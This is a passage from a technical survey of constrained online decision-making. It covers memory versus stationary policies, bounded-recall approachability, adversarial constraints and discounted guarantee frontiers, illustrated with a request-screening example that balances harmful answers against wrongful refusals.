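The fixed-policy approach assumes that the environment follows fixed probabilities. If the environment is also known and losses are discounted, a stationary policy can match the expected losses of any policy that remembers the past. The course-correcting approach does not assume fixed probabilities, and there memory can be necessary. Against an opponent, Blackwell's algorithm uses its error counts to keep limits that no stationary policy can keep.

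### What memory adds against an opponent

In the screening example, a stationary policy that refuses with probability p can only guarantee average harm of at most 1 − p and average refusals of at most p, so the lowest limit it can guarantee for both is 0.5. An adaptive policy can bring both averages down to 0.25, because its past errors show which kind of request has been arriving.

Varying the refusal probability by date does not help. Suppose the operator fixes a schedule of refusal probabilities in advance, with an average of p̄. An opponent who sends only harmful requests causes an average harm of 1 − p̄, and one who sends only harmless requests causes an average refusal rate of p̄. The two bounds still add up to 1, even if the operator draws the schedule at random. To do better, the policy has to react to what it observes.

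An ordinary change in the users can cause the same problem. When q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the harm rate of the policy with p = 0.375 rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Setting p = 0.6 would make both losses 0.24, below their limits of 0.25, but a stationary policy cannot change p.

### Expected limits and actual runs

Even when q stays at 0.4, two policies with the same expected losses can behave very differently. One refuses each request with probability 0.4. The other is a one-coin policy with a 0.4 chance of refusing everything.

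| Policy | Expected losses | Average losses in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coin for each request | (0.24, 0.24) | Close to (0.24, 0.24) |
| One coin at the start | (0.24, 0.24) | (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.6) |

With limits of 0.25, every long run of the one-coin policy exceeds one of them. This is also the policy that needs memory, because it has to store the result of its toss.

Sun and Pappas prove that their sensor scheduler can reach its optimum with a single random draw at the start, a kind of policy that Wei and colleagues also analyse. In the scheduling example, some runs then exceed the transmission budget permanently, while others stay below it. This is acceptable in Sun and Pappas's model because it limits only expected averages.

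A stationary policy cannot always replace the single draw. Suppose the screening system answers everything until it shuts down, after which it refuses everything and cannot restart. A stationary policy shuts down with some fixed probability r in each round. If r is zero, the long-run average is (0.4, 0). If r is positive, the system eventually shuts down and the long-run average is (0, 0.6). No value of r gives expected long-run averages of (0.24, 0.24), but a policy that tosses a weighted coin in the first round and remembers the result does.

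With a discount factor of 0.99, a stationary policy could match these expected losses by shutting down with a probability of about 0.7% per round. This probability shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1, and at zero the system never shuts down. The theorem that stationary policies are sufficient therefore does not extend to every problem with long-run averages.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) shows how much memory a policy needs to meet several long-run average goals in a known environment. If the goals concern expected averages, a policy may need both randomness and memory even to get close to the best result, but finite memory is always enough. If the goal is instead to maximise the probability that the actual averages meet their limits, stationary randomised policies, which use no memory, can get arbitrarily close to the optimum,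 though reaching it exactly may take infinite memory.

An operator may care about both the expected averages and the actual averages in a single run. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, optimise expected averages while requiring a minimum probability that a run's actual averages stay above given levels. They can check whether a policy meets a combination of both kinds of requirement in time polynomial in the size of the model. Approximating the whole trade-off curve takes time exponential in the number of averages.

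For some models, the operator can also replace a limit on actual runs with ordinary expected limits. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) does this by setting a separate expected limit for each group of states that a run can get stuck in. In the shutdown example, one set of limits would apply to runs that stay open and another to runs that shut down. The system cannot meet either set, so the problem has no solution, which is the right answer for an operator who needs every run to comply. According to the paper, a group should have no limit of its own if the decision in question does not affect whether the system enters it.

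### When the current state leaves out something important

Stationary policies can also fall short in a known environment when the right action depends on what has already happened. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, study systems that should reach one target as often as possible while reaching another with at least a given probability. Call the targets the goal and the checkpoint. In their example, the system must reach the checkpoint with probability 0.9, and half the runs start in each of two states:

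- In state 1, action u leads to the goal permanently. Action v finds the checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. After visiting the checkpoint, the system returns to state 1.
- In state 2, u leads to the goal and v to the checkpoint, both permanently.

In state 1, the best policy repeats v until it finds the checkpoint and then takes u, so it reaches both targets. In state 2, it takes u with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and the goal with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

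No policy that uses only the current state and the date can match this, because whenever it might take u in state 1, the system may not yet have found the checkpoint. The loss can be very small, though. Suppose a stationary policy takes u with probability 0.001 in state 1 and 0.19 in state 2. It finds the checkpoint first in 99% of the runs that start in state 1, so it still meets the requirement of 0.9, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.595. Its main drawback is that it takes longer, making about 1,000 decisions in state 1 on average, compared with 11 for the policy with memory. This would matter a great deal if there were a deadline.

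The usual theorem does not cover this problem because there is no discounting and reaching one target can still affect the chance of reaching the other. Xuan and Wang prove that it is enough to follow one stationary policy until the system reaches either target and then switch to the best policy for the remaining one. The system only has to remember its progress on each task. If the operator adds this progress to the state, a stationary policy is optimal again. In their test on a grid of 20 cells, the larger model has 120 states, and each linear programme took about two milliseconds to solve. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) also uses an enlarged model, and converts its problem of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states into one with constrained long-run averages.

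Memory makes a much larger difference under the subprocess constraints of Gan and Mandal, which limit the expected cost of the rest of the run after every possible history. Their example starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and both lead to state C. One action in C has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other does nothing. The limit on further cost is 0 for runs that start in A and 1 for runs that start in B. A stationary policy must act the same way in C wherever the run started, so it can never take the rewarding action. A policy that remembers the starting state can take it after B and earn β/2 on average, where β is the discount factor. Letting the policy depend on time instead would not help, because both kinds of run reach C at the same time.

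Gan and Mandal also prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard in these problems, even if the policy may exceed each limit slightly. The proof encodes the logic puzzle 3-SAT, in which one has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. A clause might be "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". In the encoded problem:

1. The process moves to a random clause, and the policy picks one of its three terms.
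2. The process moves to the state for that term's variable, where the policy chooses between an action that stands for "true" and one that stands for "false".
3. The rewards and limits are such that a policy that keeps its limits earns the full reward only if this choice makes the picked term true.

A stationary policy must make the same choice for x₁ whichever clause led there, so finding one that always earns the full reward means solving the puzzle. A policy with memory can treat x₁ as true after one clause and false after another, which makes the problem easy.

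For a fixed discount factor, Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a nearly optimal policy with memory. The algorithm computes which pairs of expected reward and cost can be achieved from each state. While running, the policy stores only one of these pairs as its current target and updates it after each step, so it does not need the full history. The method needs much more computation when there are several limits, because the number of combinations of reward and costs it has to check grows exponentially with the number of costs. Their reported test has one cost, four states and five actions.

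### How a small memory can keep the limits

A system facing an opponent could likewise treat its error counts as part of its state. Blackwell's algorithm would then be stationary in a formal sense, but the number of possible counts would grow for ever. Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity*, ask what a system can guarantee if its memory has a fixed size. They study two kinds of policy:

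- A *bounded-recall* policy uses only the last k rounds, including what the opponent did in them.
- A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines the probability of each action, and the outcome of the round determines the probabilities for its next state.

*Approachability with bounded memory* (2009) proves that three statements about a closed target are equivalent: bounded-recall policies can approach it, finite automata can approach it, and it contains a convex set that is approachable with unlimited memory. For the first two statements, "approach" has a slightly weaker meaning than usual, namely that for every tolerance, some policy of the given kind brings the long-run average within that tolerance of the target. Separate limits always form a convex target, so a policy with finite memory can come as close as the operator wants to meeting any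 limits that Blackwell's algorithm can keep.

The proof for automata restarts Blackwell's algorithm at regular intervals:

1. Divide the run into blocks of n rounds. At the start of each block, the system erases its counts and begins again.
2. Blackwell's guarantee holds against every opponent, including one who remembers earlier blocks. The expected distance between a block's average and the target is therefore at most C/√n for some constant C, whatever happened before.
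3. After m blocks, the overall average is the mean of the m block averages. Take the point in the target closest to each block average. The mean of these points is also in the target, because the target is convex. The overall average is therefore no further from the target than the blocks are on average.
4. The distances of individual blocks vary by chance, but a law of large numbers makes these variations average out. In the long run, the overall distance is at most C/√n plus an amount that shrinks to zero.
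5. An unfinished block contains fewer than n rounds, so its effect also disappears as the run gets longer.

*Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (Perchet, 2013) gives a bound of 2/√n for step 2 when no loss vector is longer than 1, as in the screening example. Blocks of 1,600 rounds therefore bring the long-run averages within 0.05 of the target, so with limits of 0.25 neither average exceeds 0.30. Replacing the 2 with the constant of about 1.03 from the earlier convergence proof reduces the necessary block length to 425 rounds.

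The memory requirement is small. For blocks of 1,600 rounds, the screening system's two error counts and round number have about 684 million possible combinations, so 30 bits are enough to store the current one. For a general game with c possible action pairs, Lehrer and Solan give an upper bound of order nᶜ on the number of internal states.

Strict limits are harder because they take more time. An operator with a limit of 0.01 might want to be within 0.001 of the target, which requires blocks of four million rounds under the 2/√n bound. The counts would still fit in 64 bits, but the bound would guarantee little about any shorter period.

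Restarting erases the record of past excesses, so an overall excess of up to 0.05 can persist indefinitely. Making the blocks longer over time would remove this excess, but the memory would have to grow too. The advantage of restarting is that it also erases the record of past good behaviour. With unlimited memory, 9,000 harmless requests could allow an opponent to get 3,000 harmful answers in a row. With blocks of 1,600 rounds, the expected number of harmful answers in any block is at most 480, even after a long quiet period.

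A bounded-recall policy has no counter, so it must infer from its recent actions where the current block began. Lehrer and Solan mark the start of each block with a run of about √k identical actions and prevent that run from appearing anywhere else in the block. In the screening example with k = 1,600, the system could use 41 refusals in a row as the marker. Its actions would then differ from those of Blackwell's algorithm in at most 82 rounds per block, or about 5%. This roughly doubles the error bound but leaves it proportional to 1/√k.

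### Why a sliding window can fail

An opponent can exploit a policy that bases each decision on the average over the last k rounds, though such a policy may seem simpler. Suppose a system is meant to make as few errors as possible, counting both kinds equally. It refuses if most of the last four requests were harmful, answers if most were harmless, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. The opponent repeatedly sends three harmful requests followed by three harmless ones.

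When the first harmful request of a group arrives, three of the last four requests were harmless, so the system wrongly answers it. The same happens with the second. Before the third, the last four are evenly split, and the system makes an error half the time. It makes as many errors on the group of harmless requests by wrongly refusing them. That averages five errors per six requests, while refusing everything would have caused only three. With a much longer window and groups three quarters as long as the window, the system still makes about four errors per six requests.

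Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024) prove in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall* that this problem is general. Hedge is a standard no-regret algorithm that gives exponentially more weight to actions with lower past losses. If it uses only the last M rounds, an opponent can cause regret per round that does not shrink as M grows. The same is true of any rule that ignores the order of the last M losses. A method that uses the order can reduce regret per round to order 1/√M, and no bounded-recall method can do better. Low regret is a special case of approachability, so Lehrer and Solan's 1/√k error cannot be improved in general either.

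With two actions and a window one tenth as long as the run, the worst-case regret of sliding-window Hedge grows in proportion to the run's length T (*Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs*, 2024). Restarting Hedge after each window's worth of rounds instead keeps the worst-case regret to order √T.

The evidence about Blackwell's own rule is less clear. Perchet describes an example by Zapechelnyuk in which the system bases its choices on the average of the last M rounds. The opponent can make this recent average cycle, repeatedly moving about 0.5 away from the target, even though the average over the whole run still converges. An operator in this situation would meet a limit on the lifetime average but fail a monthly one. Lehrer and Solan tried and failed to prove that the sliding-window version achieves their 1/√k bound.

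Restarting also requires a convex target. If an operator accepted either of two separate sets of error rates but nothing between them, some blocks could end near one set and some near the other, and the overall average could fall in the gap. Lehrer and Solan prove that no other finite-memory method avoids this problem if the target contains no convex approachable set. In a companion paper, *Excludability and Bounded Computational Capacity Strategies* (2003), they show that an opponent can then keep the average of any bounded-recall policy away from the target permanently. They prove the same for finite automata for some of these targets and leave the general case open.

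## Staying useful when an opponent controls the losses

A system that refuses every request stays within any limit on harmful answers, whatever the opponent does. Operators therefore usually add an objective, such as answering as many harmless requests as possible. Without limits, a no-regret algorithm can do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, even against an opponent. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that this is no longer possible in general when there is a limit.

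They define the *reward-in-hindsight*, r*(q), as the highest average reward that a fixed mixture of actions could have earned while keeping the average costs within their limits, given the frequencies q with which the opponent has taken each of its actions. A system *attains* r* if, against every opponent, its average reward ends up no lower than r*(q) and its average costs within the limits, apart from errors that shrink to zero. The limits have to hold at every late stage of the run, so the system cannot build up a large excess and count on repairing it later.

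A more modest goal is to earn the lowest value of r* over all q. Blackwell's theorem shows that the system can do this whenever the limits can be met against every q, because the reward can be treated as one more entry of the loss vector. But the system would then aim for the worst-case reward even when the opponent's actions turn out to be mild.

### The two-by-two game

The impossibility proof uses a small game with one cost, whose average must be at most 0. In each round, the system chooses a bold or cautious action while the opponent chooses whether the round is easy or hard.

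| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious action | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

Let q be the share of hard rounds and α the share of bold actions in a fixed mixture. The average reward is α − (1 − α)q and the average cost is 2αq − 1. Both rise with α, so the best mixture uses the largest α that the limit allows. This is 1 if q is at most 1/2, and 1/(2q) otherwise. The reward-in-hindsight is therefore

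- r*(q) = 1 for q up to 1/2,
- r*(q) = 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q for q from 1/2 to 1.

Suppose the first 1,000 rounds are all hard. A system that stayed within the limit was bold in at most 500 of them, so its total reward is at most 0. If the next 1,000 rounds are easy, it can earn at most 1,000 more, which brings its average reward to at most 0.5. A system that was always bold would have averaged a reward of 1, and its average cost would have been 0 because only half of the 2,000 rounds were hard. But being bold from the start would have been risky, because the average cost would have been 1 after the first 1,000 rounds and the opponent could have kept sending hard ones.

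The opponent in the proof repeats two steps:

1. It sends hard rounds until bold actions make up at most 3/4 of all the system's actions so far.
2. It sends the same number of easy rounds and returns to step 1.

If the share of bold actions never falls to 3/4, the hard rounds continue forever and the long-run average cost is at least 0.5, which breaks the limit. Otherwise the opponent keeps completing the cycle. At the end of each hard phase, at least a quarter of the system's actions have been cautious. The easy phase at most doubles the length of the run, so when it ends, at least an eighth of all actions have been cautious. Each cautious action earned at least 1 less than a bold action would have, so the average reward is at most 7/8. At that point, half of all rounds have been hard, and r* is 1.

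*Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (2026) proves a similar result for gradient equilibrium, the goal behind thresholds that adjust after each error. The proof uses increasingly long blocks of rounds. No learner can guarantee both gradient equilibrium relative to a comparison policy and a cumulative violation that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### The highest reward a system can guarantee

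Mannor and colleagues show that the system can attain the *convex hull* of r*, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds r*. In the game, this hull is the straight line 1 − q. At q = 1/2 it equals 0.5, the same average as in the example with 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy rounds.

The proof applies Blackwell's theorem to a vector that records the reward, the costs and the opponent's action. The target contains every vector whose costs are within the limits and whose reward is at least the hull's value at q. It is convex because the hull is. The reply condition holds because a system given q could earn r*(q), which is never below the hull.

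A more explicit strategy uses calibrated forecasts of the opponent's next action. In each round, the system plays the best mixture for the forecast, subject to the limits. Over the rounds with forecast qᵢ, it earns about r*(qᵢ). The average of these values is at least the hull's value at the average forecast, because the hull is convex. Calibration makes the average forecast match the opponent's actual frequencies. Mannor and colleagues knew of no efficient way to produce such forecasts in general. For the approachability strategy, they cite a general error rate of T^(−1/3) after T rounds and leave open whether 1/√T is possible.

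If r* is already convex, the system can attain it. This happens when the costs depend only on the system's actions, or only on the opponent's. With a single limit, the system cannot attain any continuous function that exceeds the hull anywhere. To prove this, Mannor and colleagues let the opponent play the mixtures that define the hull one after another, starting with those against which a looser limit would help the system most, so the system never gains by saving slack for later. With several limits there is no single order of this kind, and they left that case open.

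The screening example shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator wants as few wrongful refusals as possible, with average harm of at most 0.25. In hindsight, the lowest wrongful refusal rate is 0 if the share q of harmful requests is at most 0.25, and 1.25 − q − 0.25/q if q is larger. Because wrongful refusals are a loss and not a reward, the best guarantee is the smallest concave function that is never below this hindsight rate. It equals 0.5625q for q up to 0.4 and the hindsight rate after that.

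| Share of harmful requests | Lowest refusal rate in hindsight | Lowest rate the system can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the opponent sends 40% harmful requests for the first 62.5% of the run and only harmless requests after that. To stay within its limit, the system has to wrongly refuse requests at a rate of 0.225 in the first part. The second part creates plenty of slack, but too late for the system to use it.

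### The processor experiment

Mannor and colleagues tested two simpler methods on a power management problem. Every 16 milliseconds, a controller decided when to put a computer's processor to sleep before the next scheduled interrupt. The reward was the share of the interval spent asleep. The cost was 1 if an unscheduled interrupt arrived during sleep, because the user would then notice a delay. The controller had to keep the average cost below a limit. The data came from a 90-minute benchmark that simulates an ordinary Windows user and contains more than 500,000 interrupts.

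One method gave more weight to actions that had scored well on reward minus λ times cost. It doubled λ whenever the average cost was above the limit and halved it otherwise. The other method used recent interrupts to forecast the next one, then chose the best mixture of actions for that forecast within the limit. If the average cost was already too high, it chose the action with the lowest forecast cost instead. At the same average cost, the forecasting method saved more power. Its forecasts are guaranteed to be calibrated only when the opponent has two possible actions, and here there were ten, so the result is evidence that the heuristic works on this trace but does not test the theorem.

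### Competing only with choices that are safe in every round

Most later work still assumes an opponent but weakens the benchmark. The most common change is to compare the system only with fixed choices that would have met the limits in every round. The system itself may exceed the limits, as long as its cumulative violation grows slowly.

Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, achieve this by adding a penalty to each round's loss. The penalty is the excess over the limit multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the violation so far. An ordinary gradient method then minimises the penalised losses. A comparison choice that never breaks a limit never pays a penalty, which gives

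regret + exp(λQ) − 1 ≤ regret on the penalised losses,

where Q is at least the violation so far and λ shrinks roughly as 1/√t. After rescaling the losses, the gradient method keeps the right side below about √t plus half the exponential term, so the regret is at most about √t. The regret cannot be lower than −t/2 either, because the losses are bounded. The exponential is therefore at most 4t, and Q is at most ln(4t)/λ, or √t times logarithmic factors.

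These bounds hold at every round t, which makes the algorithm *anytime*. An earlier method by Sinha and Vaze needed to know the length of the run, T, in advance, and its bound on violations was of order √T even in early rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, by round 10,000 of a million-round run, the older bound allows a violation of 1,000 and the new one allows 100. A common workaround is to restart the algorithm with a doubled estimate of T whenever the run outlasts the current one, but each restart discards what the algorithm has learned. In simulations of routing with delay limits, the new algorithm had lower regret and violation than the restarting version.

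*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that, when each choice is described by two numbers, an algorithm can keep regret of order √T with a total violation of order T^(1/3). Many researchers had believed that a violation of order √T was unavoidable at that level of regret. Over a million rounds, the new bound is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then moves to the nearest choice that meets every limit seen so far. When the current choice breaks a new limit, that limit cuts a piece off the set of remaining choices. A large violation means a deep cut, which noticeably reduces either the set's area or its perimeter. The total violation is bounded because neither can shrink below zero.

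The weakness of this approach is its benchmark, a fixed policy that must keep expected harm within the limit in every round. In the screening example, where the limit is 0.25, such a policy must refuse at least 75% of requests. With q = 0.25, its wrongful refusal rate is 0.56. A system with low regret against this policy may therefore be much less useful than the hull shows is possible.

### Accepting a fixed fraction of the best reward

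Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, keep the original benchmark but guarantee only a fraction of its reward. They assume that some safe policy stays at least ρ below every limit in every round. Against an opponent, their algorithm earns ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward in hindsight, minus a term of order √T over T rounds, and its total violation is also of order √T. If the rewards and constraints come from a fixed distribution, the same algorithm earns the full reward, again minus a term of order √T.

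The fraction comes from a mixture of two policies, which Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. The mixture follows the safe policy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and the best policy in hindsight with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). If costs lie between −1 and 1 and the limit is 0, the mixture meets the limit in every round, by the same calculation as for safe exploration from a baseline policy. If rewards are never negative, it also earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward. Because the mixture is safe in every round, a system that competes with every such choice earns this fraction too.

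The algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues uses one no-regret method to choose actions and another to set the multipliers. If violations grow too large, the system enters a recovery phase in which it makes only safe decisions. It never needs this phase when the distribution is fixed. Against an opponent, the algorithm needs a lower bound on the margin ρ. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) uses the usual primal-dual rule for its multipliers and obtains violations of order √T, up to logarithms, without knowing ρ.

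For systems whose actions affect later states, the algorithm from Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues works without Slater's condition when constraints are random, and it also handles constraints chosen by an opponent. It estimates each cost by a plain average as long as the violation is small enough to be due to chance. When the violation grows larger, it gives recent costs more weight so that the estimates follow the opponent's changes. Cumulative violation stays of order √T, up to logarithms, even when ρ = 0. The guaranteed reward is a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward without any limits, with ρ defined somewhat more strictly, so it is zero when ρ = 0.

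The guaranteed fraction of the best reward can be small. In the screening example with a harm limit of 0.25, refusing everything gives ρ = 0.25 and a fraction of 0.2. If the reward is the share of requests that are harmless and get an answer, the best reward at q = 0.25 is 0.75. The guaranteed reward is then only 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the wrongful refusal rate can be as high as 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60.

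### Assuming that the constraints are random

The third option is to let the opponent control only the rewards, with the constraints drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. The system can then compete with the best choice that meets the limits in expectation, which is a much better benchmark. For example, if each request has a 25% chance of being harmful, that choice is to answer every request.

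Earlier algorithms for this setting relied on Slater's condition, and their violation bound was proportional to √T/ε, where ε is the slack. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) removes the dependence on slack and achieves regret of order √T and violation of order √T log T, without knowing T. Its algorithm also penalises violations exponentially, but it subtracts a correction from the running violation count after each round. The correction keeps the penalties from growing too large, which the older proofs relied on slack to do.

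Real constraints may be mostly random with some hostile interference. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues measure the interference by C, the distance between the actual expected costs and the closest fixed list of costs, summed over the run. If the share of harmful requests in the screening example rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for 5,000 of a million requests, C is 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000. When the system learns the cost of every action, including those it didn't take, their algorithm keeps both regret and violation to order √T + C, up to logarithms, without knowing C. With T = 1,000,000 requests, √T + C is 2,000, or 0.2% of requests.

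The result is much weaker when the system sees only the loss of the action it took. The standard setting then gives a regret bound of order √T + C√T, which is about a million here and guarantees nothing. Lengthening the initial random exploration to about T^(3/4) rounds reduces the regret bound to roughly 63,000 but raises the violation bound from about 2,000 to 33,000.

### How the guarantees count violations

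The following table ignores constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Work | What the system competes with | Regret | Violation | Can later slack cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Sinha | A fixed choice that is safe in every round | √T | √T | No |
| Balasundaram and colleagues | The same, for choices with two numbers | √T | T^(1/3) | No |
| Castiglioni and colleagues, hostile case | A fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward | √T | √T | Yes |
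| Yu and colleagues, random constraints | A fixed choice that is safe in expectation | √T | √T | Yes |
| Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, all costs seen | The best fixed mixture in hindsight | √T + C | √T + C | No |

When rounds below a limit can cancel out rounds above it, a system can break the limit repeatedly and still have a small total violation, as the primal-dual method did in the screening example. Yu and colleagues also give a version without cancellation for constraints chosen by an opponent, but they compare its performance only with choices that are safe in every round. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues apply their stricter count to the expected cost of the system's mixture. If they applied it to the costs that actually occur, even the best mixture could accumulate violations forever.

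With several limits, the usual method is to add up the violation of each limit separately and bound the largest total, as Castiglioni and colleagues and both 2026 papers by Stradi and coauthors do. Sarkar and Sinha use a single constraint, but an operator can combine several limits into one by taking the largest excess in each round, which is at most zero exactly when every limit holds. This combined constraint works poorly for limits that need to hold only in expectation. In the screening example with q = 0.5 and two limits of 0.25, refusing half of all requests meets both limits in expectation, yet one of the two expected losses exceeds its limit by 0.25 in every round.

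### Benchmarks that change over time

A single choice that is safe in every round may not exist, even if every round has some safe choice. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) make this objection in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* and compare the system with a sequence of choices, each of which only has to be safe in the rounds where it is used. The choice may change between rounds, but the number of changes has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

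In this setting, one forecaster publishes predictions for many decision makers with different goals and limits. Each decision maker acts as if the prediction were correct and picks the best action among those predicted to be safe, without tracking its past violations. The forecaster instead uses the history to make its predictions accurate enough over every stretch of time that each decision maker has low regret against slowly changing sequences of actions and a small violation even on its worst limit. Rounds below a limit can offset rounds above it in this measure of violation.

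Sarkar and Sinha also extend their algorithm to changing benchmarks, without allowing cancellation. Both of its bounds grow by a factor of √(1 + P), where P is the total distance that the best safe choice moves over the run. If P is 99, the bounds are ten times as large. This growth is acceptable when users' behaviour drifts, but the bounds become useless if the best choice jumps in nearly every round.

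### When users resemble an opponent

The opponent in the two-by-two game watches the system to decide when to switch. Ordinary users do not coordinate like this, but a wave of harmful requests followed by a quiet period causes the same loss in the screening example, even if nobody planned it. Bechavod and colleagues say they study hostile environments because they expect conditions to change in ways that nobody can predict.

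An operator does not have to know in advance whether an opponent controls the decisions or they come from a fixed distribution. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends some of an AI's decisions to an expert, who corrects any errors. The system tries to audit as few decisions as possible while missing at most a chosen share of the errors. Its algorithm attains the convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight when an opponent chooses the decisions, and the full reward-in-hindsight when they come from a fixed distribution, provided that errors are not too rare. In both cases the shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

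They also show that the continuous benchmark from 2009 can understate what is achievable. Suppose 10% of errors may escape, and 30% of decisions have a higher confidence score than any erroneous one. The best continuous benchmark leaves only 10% of decisions unaudited, which the system could achieve by auditing at random. Without the continuity requirement, the share that can go unaudited is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%.

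Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on human-labelled responses to unsafe requests, with GPT-5.4 as the automated judge. The share of errors that escaped was close to the target on SORRY-Bench (7,040 responses) and slightly above it on StrongREJECT (1,361 responses), which includes attempts to fool automated judges. On four data-labelling tasks, the method often saved nearly as many audits as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. No algorithm can guarantee this against an opponent, so these streams were fairly benign. They were also fixed datasets, so they did not include an attacker who probes a live filter and reacts to its audits.

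The number of requests an attacker controls also limits the damage. If attackers send 1% of a million requests and the rest come from a fixed distribution, C is at most about 10,000. For a system that observes the loss of every action, the bound of √T + C is about 11,000, or 1.1% of all requests, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is small compared with a harm limit of 0.25 but larger than a limit of 0.01.

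## How discounting changes what can be guaranteed

Blackwell's algorithm and the methods built on it give every round the same weight, so an early error matters less as the run gets longer. With a discount factor β, the first round always has weight 1 − β in the discounted average, however long the run. In an infinite run with β = 0.99, the first 69 requests carry half the total weight. If the system starts by answering 29 harmful requests in a row, its discounted average harm will exceed 0.25 whatever it does later.

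A system facing an opponent therefore cannot rely on learning from its early mistakes and having them average out over time. Kamble and colleagues show how to compute exactly what such a system can guarantee.

### Building the frontier one round at a time

Suppose we know the Pareto frontier V of the guarantees available when T rounds remain, and want the frontier for T + 1 rounds. The system's plan has two parts:

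1. It chooses a probability αₐ for each action a in the coming round.
2. For each action b that the opponent might take, it chooses a point Q(b) on V as its guarantee for the remaining rounds.

If r(a, b) is the loss vector, this plan guarantees that the discounted total of loss k is at most

max over b of [Σₐ αₐ rₖ(a, b) + βQₖ(b)].

The maximum is taken separately for each loss, as in the definition of a guarantee. The new frontier, Φ(V), is the Pareto frontier of the guarantees given by all possible plans. With no rounds left, the frontier contains only the zero vector. Starting from there, applying Φ repeatedly gives the frontiers for one round, two rounds and so on.

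In the screening example with one round left, refusing with probability s gives bounds of 1 − s on harm and s on refusals, so the best equal bound is 0.5. With two equally weighted rounds, let p be the probability of refusing the first request. If that request is harmful, the bounds on the totals are 1 − p + Q₁ for harm and Q₂ for refusals, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the second-round bounds and sum to 1. Both totals can be at most v only if 2v ≥ 2 − p. If the first request is harmless, the same reasoning gives 2v ≥ 1 + p. The best choice is p = 0.5, which gives v = 0.75, or 0.375 per round. To achieve this, the system refuses the second request with probability 0.75 after a harmful request and 0.25 after a harmless one.

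### Why there is only one long-run frontier

For an endless run, the frontier has to satisfy V = Φ(V), and Kamble and colleagues prove that exactly one frontier does. They define the distance between two frontiers as the smallest ε such that, for every point on either one, the other has a point at most ε higher in any entry. If two frontiers are ε apart, then in any plan that uses the first, replacing each Q(b) with a nearby point on the second raises the bounds by at most βε, because β multiplies everything after the coming round. Φ therefore multiplies the distance between any two frontiers by at most β, which is less than 1. If there were two different solutions, applying Φ would have to bring them closer together, but Φ leaves every solution unchanged, so there can be only one. For the same reason, applying Φ repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting frontier.

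The usual distance between sets would not work here. For example, a frontier might run in straight lines from (0, 1) to (1/n, 1/n) to (1, 0). As n grows, the system comes close to guaranteeing zero on both losses, so the frontier should converge to the point (0, 0). Under the usual distance it does not, because its two ends stay far from that point.

A similar equation holds when the environment is known, but its solution is not unique. Feinstein and colleagues apply a Bellman-type operator to the set of cost functions that policies can produce, and find that this set is the largest of the operator's fixed points. The empty set is also a fixed point, so solving the equation is not enough to identify the right set.

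### Strategies with modes

Each point on the long-run frontier has a plan that gives the action probabilities for the next round and the point to aim for after each possible opponent action. The system can therefore treat the point it is aiming for as a *mode*. Each round, it acts according to its current mode, observes the opponent's action and moves to the next mode. Kamble and colleagues call such a strategy stationary because the table of modes never changes. In the terms used here, it is an adaptive policy because the current mode depends on the past.

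The next mode depends on the opponent's last action but not on the system's own. If a plan continued differently after different actions by the system, the system could average those continuations. The set of guarantees is convex, so some point on the frontier would be at least as good as the average. In the screening example, the system needs to remember which requests were harmful but not which ones it answered. Blackwell's rule, by contrast, counts actual errors. The frontier is the same if the opponent must choose every request in advance, so an opponent gains nothing by watching the system's actions.

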